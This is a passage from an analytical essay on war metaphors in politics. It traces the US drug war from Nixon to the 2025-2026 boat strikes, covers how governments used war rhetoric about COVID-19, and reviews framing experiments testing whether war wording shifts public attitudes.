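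War language accompanied this medical programme without obvious conflict. In *Statement About the Drug Abuse Office and Treatment Act of 1972*, Nixon marked the signing of a treatment law that both houses had passed unanimously by calling it a "frontal assault" on public enemy number one (Nixon, 1972). As with the Women's Field Army and early detection of cancer, the military vocabulary did not dictate the measures.

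The Richard Nixon Foundation also claims, in *Mythbusting the "War on Drugs"*, that the phrase was "largely a media invention". Two days after the speech, the New Zealand newspaper Press was indeed referring to a "war on drug addiction" (*Campaign against drugs*, 1971). But the administration soon adopted the phrase. A Treasury official's speech of March 1972 was titled *President Nixon's War on Drug Abuse* (Rossides, 1972), and Nixon himself spoke of "the war on drugs" that September.

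### From drug abuse to the pusher

War needs an opponent who can lose, but heroin cannot surrender or feel afraid. A government that takes the war metaphor seriously therefore has to act against the people who make, sell or use the drug. According to The Nation, a war requires a group that the public can regard as dangerous and not quite human, and drug users come to fill that place, although the policy was supposed to free them from addiction.

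Between June 1971 and September 1972, the enemy in Nixon's statements shifted from drug abuse, a social problem, to the people who sold heroin. In January 1972 he created the Office for Drug Abuse Law Enforcement to carry out a "concentrated assault on the street level heroin pusher". In September, on a visit to the Mexican border, he said that keeping drugs out was as crucial as keeping out "armed enemy invaders". The same text, *Statement About Drug Abuse Law Enforcement* (Nixon, 1972), criticised judges who gave convicted heroin dealers light sentences, and called these judges a "weak link".

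Goldberg's account of how the new office began is better evidence than the speeches because it describes a disagreement inside the government. In 1970 the main federal drug agency, the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, had decided to pursue major traffickers instead of users and street dealers. Its director told Congress that this would mean fewer arrests but do more to reduce supply. In 1971 the White House asked the bureau to return to the street, apparently because more arrests would look like a successful offensive. The bureau resisted, so the White House set up its own office. Within a month this office had chosen 33 cities for its strike forces, which could use wiretaps and no-knock warrants. Arrests rose quickly, and the administration publicised the numbers.

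The war metaphor may have encouraged the arrest of small dealers, because commanders show progress by counting captures and small dealers are the easiest people to capture. But Nixon faced an election in November 1972, and his administration would have wanted arrests to announce even if it had never called the campaign a war.

In April 1973 the office's agents made two no-knock raids on homes in Collinsville, Illinois, which drew heavy criticism. The administration abolished the office that June, and Congress later repealed the federal no-knock law. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) took over on 1 July 1973 and went back to pursuing the upper levels of the trade. Nixon had proposed the DEA in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1973* (Nixon, 1973), where he declared an "all-out, global war on the drug menace". The DEA still quotes his description of the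 opponent as "a resourceful, elusive, worldwide enemy", which fits a smuggling network but not a drug.

In September 1973 Nixon announced that the country had "turned the corner on drug addiction". His next budget cut funding for treatment and rehabilitation by $33 million, the first reduction of his presidency, though Goldberg notes that by then there were more places in treatment than people asking for them. Nixon distinguished sellers from users to the end, and in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Legislation To Control Drug Trafficking* (Nixon, 1974) he still proposed rehabilitation for users and strong enforcement against traffickers. In practice the distinction is hard to keep, because many people who use heroin also sell small amounts to pay for their supply.

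### Soldiers, sentences and surplus equipment

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the American army as a police force. Congress loosened it in 1981. According to the House report on the change, some commanders had been refusing to give the police even legal help because the old law was unclear. The new law also let military personnel operate and maintain equipment lent by the armed forces to civilian drug agencies. By 1983, the Defense Department's policy was to cooperate as far as practicable, within the limits of military readiness and the tradition of keeping soldiers out of direct policing, according to testimony from the government's auditors, *Military Cooperation With Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (GAO, 1983). *Posse Comitatus Revisited*, a legal study, attributes the 1981 law to the growing drug problem and the failure of the police to stop the inflow of drugs.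 It concludes that the law made possible the extensive use of the military in civilian policing.

The harshest sentencing law came five years later. In June 1986 the basketball player Len Bias died after taking cocaine, two days after the Boston Celtics had drafted him. With elections approaching, Congress passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act within months, and Ronald Reagan signed it on 27 October. It required at least five years in prison for selling 500 grams of powder cocaine or only 5 grams of crack, a smokable form of the same drug. Most of the people whom federal courts sentenced for crack were black, so the heavier penalties fell mostly on them.

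A defence act covering 1990 and 1991 allowed the Pentagon to give surplus military equipment to federal and state agencies for drug work. A 1996 law extended the transfers to law enforcement generally, with preference for work against drugs and terrorism, and the scheme is now known as the 1033 programme after a section of that law. Congress had justified the scheme by the war on drugs, but it went on to supply police forces for other purposes too.

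Drug arrests, imprisonment and spending all grew. The FBI estimated about 580,000 drug arrests in 1980 and nearly 1.9 million in 2006, most of them for possession. Federal prisons held roughly 5,000 people for drug offences in 1980 and nearly 100,000 by 2010. The federal drug budget grew from about $100 million a year around the start of the campaign to about $25 billion four decades later, partly because of inflation. In the early 1990s about two-thirds of the budget went to reducing supply, mainly through enforcement, and one-third to treatment and prevention, roughly the reverse of the 1972 split.

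The drug war explains only part of the rise in American incarceration. Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran experiments on crime metaphors, illustrated the power of metaphor with the quadrupling of the incarceration rate after Reagan declared his war on drugs. But drug offenders make up only about a fifth of the people in American prisons and jails. Longer sentences for violent crime and other offences account for much of the rise, and a metaphor about drugs could have contributed to those only indirectly.

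### Which came first

On the rival account, politicians wanted to punish drug users and sellers long before anyone declared a war, and they chose the metaphor because it suited them. Goldberg's history strongly supports this view. Federal officials had been arresting users and doctors since the 1910s. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics, founded in 1930, favoured heavy fines and severe mandatory sentences for first convictions. In 1951, when many Americans linked narcotics with communism, Congress held only cursory hearings before passing the Boggs Act, which set the first federal mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences. Goldberg concludes that Nixon's proposals changed the technique, size and scope of federal policy but kept assumptions more than sixty years old.

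People were also the target before 1971. When Lyndon Johnson announced a new drug bureau in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 1 of 1968* (Johnson, 1968), he served notice on "the pusher and the peddler" and promised to root them out. In *State of the Union Message to the Congress on Law Enforcement* (American Presidency Project), Nixon cited an FBI count showing that serious crime had risen 122% between 1960 and 1968, and a 1968 poll that named lawlessness as the top domestic problem. In *Campaign Statement About Crime and Drug Abuse* (Nixon), he combined the two issues into a single "war on crime and drugs".

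The timing of the sentencing laws makes it harder to blame them on the war metaphor. Nixon signed a law in 1970 that repealed most of the mandatory minimums of the 1950s, and eight months later he called drug abuse "public enemy number one". Congress did not bring the minimums back on a large scale until 1986. If war language produced mandatory sentences, it did so only after fifteen years, and in combination with crack, Bias's death and an election.

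The phrase "war on drugs" most plausibly mattered in bringing the military into drug enforcement. A government can expand arrests and imprisonment, which are ordinary tools of criminal justice, without talking about war. But most Americans expect soldiers to fight wars and not to police their own country, so using the military against smugglers needs a justification that a police campaign does not, and the phrase supplies one. Still, nobody has shown that Congress would have refused the 1981 law without it, and lawmakers had a practical reason for passing the law.

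The Nation goes too far when it argues that the war metaphor makes other drug policies unimaginable. It contrasts the United States with Portugal, which stopped prosecuting simple possession in 2001 and expanded treatment. But Californians voted in 2000 to offer treatment instead of prison for minor drug offences, while politicians were still talking about the drug war. Oregon's voters decriminalised possession of small amounts in 2020, though the state's legislature restored criminal penalties in 2024. The Nation's own example from AIDS also shows that people can stop a war on a disease from becoming a war on its patients. In 1986 Californians rejected a measure that could have allowed the state to quarantine everyone with HIV, though almost 30% voted for it.

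### Dropping the phrase

Gil Kerlikowske, a former Seattle police chief, became Barack Obama's director of drug policy in 2009, running the office that coordinated the policy. That May he made the critics' point himself, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted to stop talking about a war on drugs because people see it as a war on them, and the government was not at war with its own citizens.

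Policy changed only in part. In 2010 Congress cut the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine from 100:1 to 18:1, and later in the decade the number of drug offenders in federal prisons began to fall. But the police still made about 1.5 million drug arrests in 2015, down from about 1.7 million in 2009. Under Obama, more than half of the federal drug budget still went to law enforcement and interdiction, as the Richard Nixon Foundation has pointed out. That was down from two-thirds in the early 1990s, though the comparison is rough because officials have changed what they count as drug spending. The case suggests that dropping a phrase does little by itself once agencies, sentencing laws and budgets are in place to carry on the policy.

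Kerlikowske's claim about how people hear the phrase is testable, but there appear to be few experiments on war wording and drug policy. In the best-known related experiment, reported in *Does It Matter How We Refer to Individuals with Substance-Related Conditions?* (2010), John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff had more than 500 mental health clinicians read about the same patient, described as either a "substance abuser" or someone with a "substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" were more inclined to blame him and to favour punitive measures. This supports the idea that labelling a person can harden attitudes, even among professionals, but the experiment did not test the word "war". The crime experiments did not either, though they suggest that any effect of a single metaphor on policy preferences would be only a few points.

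Opinion surveys can't show whether war wording makes people want to punish drug users. In a 2014 Pew survey, 67% of Americans wanted the government to focus more on treating users of drugs such as heroin and cocaine, and 26% wanted it to focus more on prosecuting them. By then officials were using the phrase "war on drugs" less often, but crime had also been falling for two decades and more white families were losing relatives to opioids. A useful experiment would describe the same programme as a war on drugs, a war on traffickers or a plan to reduce drug deaths, and then ask separately about punishing sellers and punishing users. If people come to see everyone who handles a drug as the enemy, and not only the drug, the first wording should raise support for punishing users more than the second does.

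### Strikes at sea

On 2 September 2025 the United States military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs. Earlier governments had mostly sent the Coast Guard to stop such boats, seize the cargo and arrest the crew. According to BTPM's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026), an Associated Press report, the first strike killed nine people and a second killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The White House confirmed the second strike and defended it as self-defence that complied with the laws of armed conflict. Some legal scholars replied that killing the survivors would have been illegal in any circumstances, including armed conflict.

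The administration's use of "armed conflict" has a legal purpose. Police may normally kill a suspect only to stop an imminent threat to life, but in an armed conflict soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. In early 2025 the State Department listed several Latin American cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. That October the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with cartels and regarded the smugglers as unlawful combatants. Southern Command, which runs American military operations in most of Latin America, calls the dead "narco-terrorists".

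Whether such a conflict exists depends on facts, not only on what a president declares. International courts look for an organised armed group and sustained violence between it and the government. Some cartels are organised and have fought the Mexican army for years. But the deaths Donald Trump cites as his reason for the attacks are overdoses, and the military describes the boats it struck as in transit and does not mention them shooting back. If the critics are right, "war" is still a metaphor here, even though the military is using real weapons.

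Officials have also chosen between war and policing as it suited them. In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid and took him to the United States to face charges. Members of the administration called the raid a "law enforcement" operation that did not need Congress's approval, according to CBS News' *Senate advances war powers resolution to limit further Trump strikes on Venezuela*. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution limiting further attacks there. A week later, after pressure from Trump, two Republicans changed sides and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to dismiss it, according to AP's *Senate Republicans defeat Venezuela war powers resolution*. Officials described the boat strikes as war and the raid as an arrest, though both were part of the same campaign. That fits the rival account well, since officials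 seem to have chosen the policy before the words for it.

The older metaphor probably contributed, because half a century of talk about a drug war made the announcement sound less strange. It cannot have been enough on its own, since presidents of both parties had used the phrase for decades without ordering such strikes. The war on terror looks like a closer precedent, because it gave officials a practised routine for killing members of listed groups from the air.

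The death toll from the strikes was 128 in early February 2026, according to AP's *US strikes another alleged drug-trafficking boat in Eastern Pacific* (2026). Hours before the military announced that month's first strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had claimed, without giving evidence, that some top traffickers in the region had stopped work indefinitely. By October, 70 strikes had killed at least 235 people, according to CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says*. A strike on 30 November killed six more. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes it as the 73rd that the government has disclosed and gives the Associated Press total of at least 246 dead, while the news agency UPI counts at least 249.

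The military has usually released a video of the explosion but no evidence of drugs on board. Critics also doubt that the strikes can do much about overdoses, because the fentanyl that causes many of them usually enters the US overland from Mexico, as DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) notes. Trump says the strikes have reduced both the drug supply and overdose deaths, but a fall in deaths could have other causes, such as wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone.

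The campaign was still under way on 1 December 2026. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the dispute over its legality continued. In September, senior House Democrats had introduced another measure to end it (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence bill. The Pentagon's inspector general was reviewing whether commanders had followed their own targeting procedure, but not whether the strikes were legal. The US government was also seeking to extend the campaign to land. Hegseth said in August that Colombia, Guatemala and Honduras had agreed to joint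 operations against criminal groups, but Guatemala denied it.

The UN special rapporteur Ben Saul concluded in September that the strikes were unlawful and could plausibly amount to crimes against humanity, according to *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), an article on the news site Freedom Bunker that cites the magazine Task & Purpose. The article also describes two lawsuits. In one, the families of two Trinidadian men who died in October 2025 are suing for wrongful death. In the other, Ecuadorian fishermen allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March 2026 and severely burned two of the 17 crew. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband.

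## COVID-19 as a war in the speeches and acts of governments

In early 2020, dozens of governments faced the same new virus within a few weeks of one another. Some leaders called the response a war and others refused to, so the two groups can be compared in a way that the mostly American histories of cancer and drugs don't allow.

### Who declared war, and for what

Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for a "people's war" against the virus in February 2020. The authorities had already sealed off Wuhan, where the outbreak began, on 23 January. Leaders elsewhere took up the language in March, for different purposes.

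| Speaker | Date in 2020 | Words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron, France | 16 March | "We are at war" | Announcing limits on movement and emergency legislation |
| Boris Johnson, Britain | 17 March | "Any wartime government" | Promising support for the economy |
| Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, Portugal | 18 March | "A real war" | Declaring a state of emergency |
| Donald Trump, United States | 18 March | "A wartime President" | Justifying the closure of part of the economy |
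| Pedro Sánchez, Spain | 21 March | "An enemy we are still getting acquainted with" | Explaining why the outbreak was out of control |
| António Guterres, United Nations | 26 March | "We are at war with a virus" | Asking the G20 countries for a joint "war-time plan" |

Castro Seixas (2021), in *War Metaphors in Political Communication on Covid-19*, analysed most of these speeches and found seven uses of the metaphor, from preparing people for hardship to shifting blame. She concludes that the metaphor is not harmful in itself. Some of the uses do look benign. On 23 March Guterres asked armies everywhere to cease fire so that the world could face its common enemy, and Rebelo de Sousa said the real enemy was discouragement and tiredness. But Castro Seixas chose speeches that relied on military language and studied the speakers' aims, and she acknowledges that how listeners responded is a separate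 question.

Macron's speech became the best known. He said "Nous sommes en guerre" six times, according to the Université de Lorraine. Castro Seixas counts the word "war" seven times, presumably because Macron also specified a "health war". He announced that the government would legislate by decree where necessary and suspended all reforms, beginning with a pension reform that had provoked months of strikes.

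Macron never used the word "confinement", the French term for lockdown, in his address. AFP's *Macron en chef de guerre martial et prudent* (2020) noted that he left the details to his ministers and that his measures hardly differed from those Italy and Spain had taken a few days earlier. The official text, *Adresse aux Français du Président de la République Emmanuel Macron* (2020), records that he had closed schools, restaurants and non-essential shops before he spoke of war. Much of the policy in France, as in China, came before the talk of war.

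### Germany, Sweden and Brazil

On 11 April the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, contradicted the leaders who had called the pandemic a war. He did so in a televised Easter address, which DW described as the first formal television address to the nation by a German president outside Christmas. "No, this pandemic is not a war," he said, because nations were not fighting nations and soldiers were not fighting soldiers. He called it "a test of our humanity", according to Euronews' *Coronavirus pandemic 'test of our humanity,' German president says* (2020). Sweden's prime minister, Stefan Löfven, had used no military metaphors in his address to the country on 22 March.

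Castro Seixas points out that Germany managed the crisis much as France did, but without the war language. Sweden used neither war language nor a lockdown, relying more on voluntary restraint. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president, opposed lockdowns but used the war metaphor to justify treating patients with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug of doubtful value against the virus. A government evidently did not need war language to impose a lockdown, and could use it without imposing one.

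The comparison cannot show much more than that. Steinmeier's office is largely ceremonial, and he spoke weeks after Germany had imposed its restrictions. The chancellor, Angela Merkel, had more influence over policy. She did not declare a war in her address of 18 March, but she called the pandemic the greatest challenge to the country's solidarity since the Second World War. A government's language and policies can also have the same cause. Löfven's government trusted citizens to act responsibly, which could explain both its mild language and its mild rules.

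Whether a country locked down is also a crude measure of the effect of war language, which might change how strictly the police enforce the rules or how people regard those who break them. France required people to carry a signed form when they left home and Germany did not, which fits the critics' expectations. But Germany's states set many of their own rules, while Paris governs France centrally, and two countries are too few to separate these explanations. Evidence in the metaphor's favour has the same problem. The Portuguese generally obeyed the state of emergency after their president's war speech, but they had other reasons to take the virus seriously, including an ageing population and a health service weakened by austerity.

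### What Twitter users and patients said

*Framing COVID-19* (Wicke and Bolognesi, 2020) measured how widely the public used war language. The researchers collected English-language tweets with coronavirus hashtags from 20 March to 2 April 2020 and kept one per user so a few prolific people could not dominate the sample. Of the 203,756 remaining tweets, 5.32% contained at least one of 91 war-related words. In three further samples, the share was between 5.5% and 6.9%.

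A low share is unsurprising, because most sentences about any subject contain no vivid metaphor. Words associated with storms appeared in 1.49% of the tweets, with tsunamis in 1.13% and with monsters in 0.68%. War was clearly the most common of the four, though all these figures are rough. The war list included "peace", "threat" and "violence", which people may have meant literally, and the tsunami list included "period". "Fight" and "fighting", which people may use about a virus without thinking of soldiers, made up about 40% of the war words, while "war" itself appeared only about once in every 190 tweets.

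War words appeared mostly in tweets about diagnosis, treatment and politics, and rarely in tweets about family and friends. Wicke and Bolognesi infer that the metaphor suits hospital work better than the experience of staying away from relatives.

For *The Road Less Traveled* (2022), Deng, Yang and colleagues interviewed 33 people who had been in hospital with COVID-19 in Chongqing, China. Only 19 of the patients' 406 metaphors were about war. The researchers judged 16 of those positive, but seven of the ten journey metaphors negative. One patient ate three big meals a day and told herself she would defeat the virus. Others described doctors and nurses as the fighters and themselves as the civilians being protected, so they had no battle of their own to lose.

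This differs from the forum posts by people with incurable cancer, some of whom felt they were failing in a battle. Most people recover from COVID-19, and everyone in the Chongqing study had survived long enough to be interviewed. Two of the researchers worked at the hospital that had treated the patients, which may have encouraged the patients to praise its staff.

### Emergency powers

Critics feared that people who believed they were at war would let their government do almost anything. Their main example, which Wicke and Bolognesi cite, was Hungary, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán took wide emergency powers in spring 2020 that let him rule by decree. It is hard to trace these powers to the war metaphor. Orbán had already kept Hungary under a declared migration emergency for years, and the "war plan" that Schnell and Ervas (2022) quote from him in *Intercultural discussion of conceptual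 universals in discourse* dates from the second wave, months after he obtained the powers.

In Bulgaria, the military element went beyond speech. *We are at war* (Giorgis, Semenets and Todorova, 2023) reports that the government set up a National Operational Headquarters on 26 February 2020, eleven days before the first confirmed cases. Its chairman, a military doctor whom people called "The General", gave morning briefings in uniform until May. The government declared a state of emergency, put checkpoints at city exits and removed park benches to stop people gathering. The chief prosecutor called for "almost martial law". Italy later put a general, Francesco Paolo Figliuolo, in charge of vaccine logistics. Semino, whom the paper quotes, sees a fuzzy boundary between literal and metaphorical war in such cases.

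Giorgis and colleagues think that war rhetoric and heavy restrictions helped make Bulgarians sceptical later, when few accepted vaccination. They also mention disinformation, long-standing distrust of politicians and three parliamentary elections in 2021, any of which could have had the same effect. Portugal's president also declared "a real war", and a naval officer who appeared in combat uniform ran the country's vaccination campaign, yet by autumn 2021 Portugal had vaccinated about 85% of its people, one of the highest rates in the world. If military language and uniforms increase distrust, they probably do so where people already distrust the state.

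### Health workers and missing masks

Describing nurses as soldiers can make their deaths look like part of the job. Schnell and Ervas report the objection that calling health workers heroes implies they chose the danger and also diminishes other essential workers. China made the comparison to soldiers unusually concrete. Medical teams took an oath before leaving for the worst-hit areas, and officials signed contracts resembling military orders.

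It is much less clear that war language left anyone less protected. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Macron promised masks for health workers in his war speech. A leader who calls health workers soldiers invites people to ask where their equipment is. Showing harm would require finding officials or hospital managers who used the danger of war to justify accepting infections among staff, or comparing staff protection at similar hospitals where the language differed.

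Critics also suspected that governments used war language to excuse shortages and their own late response. Castro Seixas interprets Sánchez's speech this way, arguing that its emphasis on how little anyone knew about the enemy drew attention away from Spain's slow reaction. The excuse was partly true, because the virus was new. It also helped him only briefly, since on 20 May he apologised for mistakes, though he still cited urgency, scarce resources and the lack of precedent.

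In France the prime minister, Édouard Philippe (2020), explained the lack of masks to the National Assembly on 21 March in ordinary industrial terms. In February, he said, the government had asked the four main manufacturers to raise output, but factories cannot do this overnight. He explained this without the war metaphor, though he had used it two days earlier when he warned the Senate that the battle would be long. In Italy, when vaccines ran low in April 2021, the media used the metaphor to publicise the shortage, complaining that the country was running out of "munitions".

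### Who became the enemy

On 19 March 2020, the day after he called himself a wartime president, Trump promised to "defeat the Chinese virus". Castro Seixas regards this as scapegoating, meant to distract from the weeks Trump had spent playing down the danger.

Trump's sentence combines a war metaphor with a place name, and the place name alone could encourage hostility towards people of Asian descent. Sontag describes how Europeans blamed one another for syphilis without using war language about the disease. The war metaphor could increase the hostility by making the country of origin seem like an attacker, but the speech alone is not enough to show this. An experiment could test it by giving readers texts that say "the Chinese virus" or "the coronavirus", with and without war language, and then asking about their attitudes to Asian neighbours.

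Bulgarian war rhetoric cast some citizens as the enemy. Prime Minister Boyko Borissov blamed "undisciplined people who spread the infection", and in November 2021 a doctor argued that the country was in a biological war and should tolerate unvaccinated people less. Opponents of the rules then adopted the language of war too. The head of a restaurant owners' association said of new restrictions, "If they want a war, they will have one." Other protesters described disinfectant in schools as a chemical war on children.

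### "A wartime situation"

*Supportive or Confining?* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence of harm to a particular group. It draws on interviews with 11 disabled people in mainland China and six staff members who worked with them. One participant, a woman registered in Wuhan, needed regular medication for a mental disability and could not leave home to buy it during the lockdown. When she asked a community official for help, he said it was "a wartime situation", all resources were at the front and he could not take care of her.

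When a woman with a physical disability volunteered to distribute supplies and take temperatures, the community director told her she was not qualified and should not cause trouble. A community worker asked what personal gain or loss mattered when national security was at stake.

These answers matter because officials were using the implications of war to decide whom to help. In other cases from the pandemic, critics usually have to infer this link between the metaphor and officials' decisions. But the officials might have refused anyway. Another community worker said that her office had three employees and a few volunteers, and a worker with no time can give whatever justification is common at the moment. Several of the hardships that Chen and colleagues describe, such as deaf people being unable to lip-read through masks, have nothing to do with the metaphor.

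Chen and colleagues also credit the war mobilisation with benefits. In Wuhan the government raised the monthly living allowance for poor disabled people from 130 to 180 yuan in urban areas and from 110 to 160 in rural ones, and the nursing allowance from 100 to 150 yuan. Because the researchers use the mobilisation to explain both the extra money and the refusals, their explanation is hard to test. They had no comparison group and chose participants who could tell them the most, so the study can't show how common such refusals were. A comparison with disabled people in a country whose officials avoided war talk, such as Sweden, would help, but it would have to account for Sweden's much looser restrictions.

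### A country already at war

Ukraine had been fighting Russian aggression in its eastern regions since 2014. According to Giorgis and colleagues, the war metaphor for the pandemic spread less widely there than in other countries because "war" already meant that fighting. In May 2020 President Volodymyr Zelensky used a sports metaphor instead, claiming that Ukrainians were "masters of sports" in the struggle against the coronavirus. Critics mocked the claim by citing the infection figures. By December, though, he was saying "Coronavirus is war."

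Some of the people with most reason to object to the war metaphor used it too. A Ukrainian infectious disease doctor said in September 2021 that the country had two front lines, one in battle and one in medicine. She was comparing her colleagues with soldiers whose deaths the public knew about, so the remark was probably less of a cliché than it would have been in Paris. Giorgis and colleagues drew on speeches and media reports rather than a survey, so they can describe what prominent Ukrainians said but not what most soldiers, veterans or displaced people thought. They add that in Italy, troops patrolling the streets during the first lockdown revived bad memories among older people.

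### Firefighters instead of soldiers

Wicke and Bolognesi describe the hashtag #ReframeCovid, which two Spanish linguists, Inés Olza and Paula Pérez-Sobrino, appear to have started. People used it to collect articles, advertisements and other texts that described the pandemic without war metaphors, for example as a football match, a game or a storm. Contributors sent in whatever caught their attention, so the collection shows how many alternatives existed but not how often people used them. Wicke and Bolognesi recommend offering people a "menu" of metaphors, an idea Semino's team had developed for cancer, because no single image covers hospital care, isolation and the slowing of infections.

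In *Not Soldiers but Fire-fighters* (2021), Semino drew on the #ReframeCovid collection and a large body of English news articles to argue for fire, especially forest fire, as an alternative to the war metaphor. Like war, fire conveys danger and urgency, but it also helps to explain contagion. Flames spread from tree to tree as the virus spreads from person to person, and a gap between the trees stops them, so staying apart makes sense as a way of fighting the fire. Embers can flare up after the main blaze is out, which explains why governments kept some restrictions when cases fell. The metaphor can also represent inequality, with crowded housing and poor working conditions as the dry wood.

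Fire also has no intentions, and nobody expects it to surrender. Comparing the virus to a fire gives people no foreign army to hate, though they may still look for someone to blame for starting it. But the comparison keeps some of the implications that critics disliked in the war metaphor. Firefighters are heroes who sometimes die at work, so nurses compared to them would still be heroes in danger. Fires burn out when they run out of fuel, and someone who took that part of the comparison literally might conclude that the best policy was to let the virus spread until it had no one left to infect.

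## Experiments on war language about COVID-19

Leaders who called the pandemic a war wanted people to take the virus seriously and accept restrictions, while their critics feared that people would accept too much. Both sides assumed that the word changes what listeners think. From the spring of 2020, several teams tested that assumption with framing experiments, mostly on people living under the restrictions at the time.

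### "Battle" and "struggle"

For the largest set of experiments, reported in *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, Schnepf and Christmann (2021) recruited 1,114 people in the United States and Germany. To isolate the military part of the metaphor, they compared "battle" and "war" with "struggle", which sounds about as unpleasant as "battle" but isn't specifically military.

In an experiment on 27 April 2020, Americans on Mechanical Turk read a made-up newspaper clipping that described the pandemic as either a battle or a struggle. The analysis excluded 34 of the 208 participants for rushing through the questionnaire. The remaining 174 rated their fear of the virus and the speed of its spread from 1 to 100, and chose which policies they supported. They also described how they would react to a stranger who came close enough to cough on them.

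The battle wording had none of the effects a leader would want. Battle readers were no more afraid than struggle readers (64 against 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance) and no more likely to support curfews or compulsory masks. Struggle readers were more likely to support mandatory distancing (p < .01). The effect critics feared did not appear either, since battle readers did not describe more confrontational reactions to the stranger.

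People who read about a battle also thought the virus was spreading slightly more slowly, and the whole difference came from Republicans. Republicans averaged 77 after reading about a battle and 88 after reading about a struggle, while Democrats averaged about 88 either way. Schnepf and Christmann suggest that people who already thought the news exaggerated the pandemic resisted when an article used a dramatic word. This is plausible, and a Pew survey from the time found that conservatives were more likely to consider the coverage overdramatised. But the result rests on about 50 Republicans, and party made no difference to the effect on fear or on support for policies.

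In early July 2020 they ran two larger experiments, with 476 Germans and 430 Americans, after preregistering their hypotheses. The headline was now "War against Corona" or "Struggle against Corona" (*Krieg* and *Ringen* in German). They also gave half the participants a dry factual report and the other half a doctor's account of his own experiences, because a vivid story might suit a war metaphor better.

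In Germany the choice of word made no reliable difference. People who read the war wording scored slightly higher on fear, perceived spread and support for restrictions (6.85 against 6.60 on a nine-point scale), but chance could explain each gap. As predicted, support for restrictions was higher when the war wording was paired with the doctor's story and the struggle wording with the factual report (p < .05). This is weak evidence, because only one of the several outcomes tested showed the pattern and it did not appear in the American sample.

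The Americans who read "struggle" thought the virus was spreading faster and supported restrictions more than those who read "war". This agrees with part of the April result, so it is less likely to be a fluke. Neither American experiment included a neutral wording, so "struggle" may have raised concern, or "war" may have lowered it.

### Six Italian dilemmas

Panzeri and colleagues tested the option of avoiding metaphor altogether. In June 2020, just after a strict lockdown of almost two months, they gave 202 Italians six short texts about problems of the pandemic. The topics included who should get a future vaccine, whether the state should force people to use a tracing app, and how hospitals had coped without enough protective equipment. For 106 participants, each text contained four to six war expressions, while the other 96 read the same texts without them.

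After each text, participants chose three of six options. The options came in opposed pairs, such as temporarily suspending civil liberties or always protecting them, and one option in each pair fitted the logic of war. Choosing the warlike option every time would give a score of 18.

The average was 3.37 choices out of eighteen for the war texts and 3.04 for the plain ones (p = .25). Given the spread of the scores, the true difference probably lies between 0.3 fewer and 0.9 more choices for the war texts. War language might therefore have shifted the average reader by up to one choice, much less than the newspapers that worried about authoritarianism had warned of. The participants were not typical Italians, since most were students or graduates, nearly two-thirds were women, and on average they placed themselves left of centre.

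### Right-leaning readers

Panzeri and colleagues also reported that the war texts did influence right-leaning people, and people who got their news from social media and "independent" channels. They describe their hypotheses about individual traits as "more exploratory than confirmatory". They measured about ten traits and used an automatic procedure to keep the useful ones. Such a search often finds something by chance, and its p-values are too low because they don't account for the search.

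They then analysed the two groups of readers separately. Among people who read the war texts, those further to the right chose more warlike options (β = .38, p < .001). Among people who read the plain texts, politics did not predict the choices. These results do not prove that the metaphor affects right-leaning readers, because a relationship can be significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between them. The proper test is whether the relationship differs between the groups.

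Panzeri and colleagues had run that test in a combined analysis, but set it aside because some of its predictors overlapped too much to give reliable estimates. In that analysis, the effect of politics differed between the war texts and the plain ones (p = .01), so the finding about the right has some support. The finding about news sources has almost no support, because people who relied on social media and independent channels chose more warlike options whichever version they had read. The gap between the two versions grew with the use of television and newspapers, which is the opposite of what the paper's explanation requires.

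Other experiments do not settle the matter. The crime metaphors moved Republicans least in 2013, and in Schnepf and Christmann's first experiment the battle wording made Republicans think the virus was spreading more slowly. Panzeri and colleagues argue that people accept the implications of a metaphor when these fit what they already believe. This could reconcile the results, because the Italian and American right wanted different things. In March 2020 Matteo Salvini, who led Italy's right-wing opposition, was demanding "war measures", while many Republicans thought the threat exaggerated. But it is easy to find an explanation for opposite results after seeing them. Testing this one would take a prediction registered beforehand and several hundred people from each side of politics.

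### Soldiers and heroes

Critics of the metaphor also worried that people who think of nurses as soldiers would accept their deaths. Blankshain, Glick and Lupton (2022), in *“War on Covid” rhetoric does little to shape public attitudes*, describe the most direct test of this. In 2020 they surveyed about 1,500 Americans, whom they selected to match the population in age, education, race and sex. Each participant read about proposed legislation to support essential workers, with one of three descriptions:

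- the workers "deserve our unwavering support";
- they are "soldiers on the frontlines of a war against a deadly enemy";
- they are "brave heroes in this public health emergency".

The last version let the researchers separate the effect of war from the effect of any talk of a crisis.

Neither dramatic version changed people's views on their duty to avoid spreading the virus, on financial support for essential workers, or on whether some workers have to take risks for society. This was true in both parties, although Republicans were less supportive of restrictions and more accepting of the risks to begin with. So, at least after a single reading, calling workers soldiers did not make people noticeably more willing to see them exposed to the virus.

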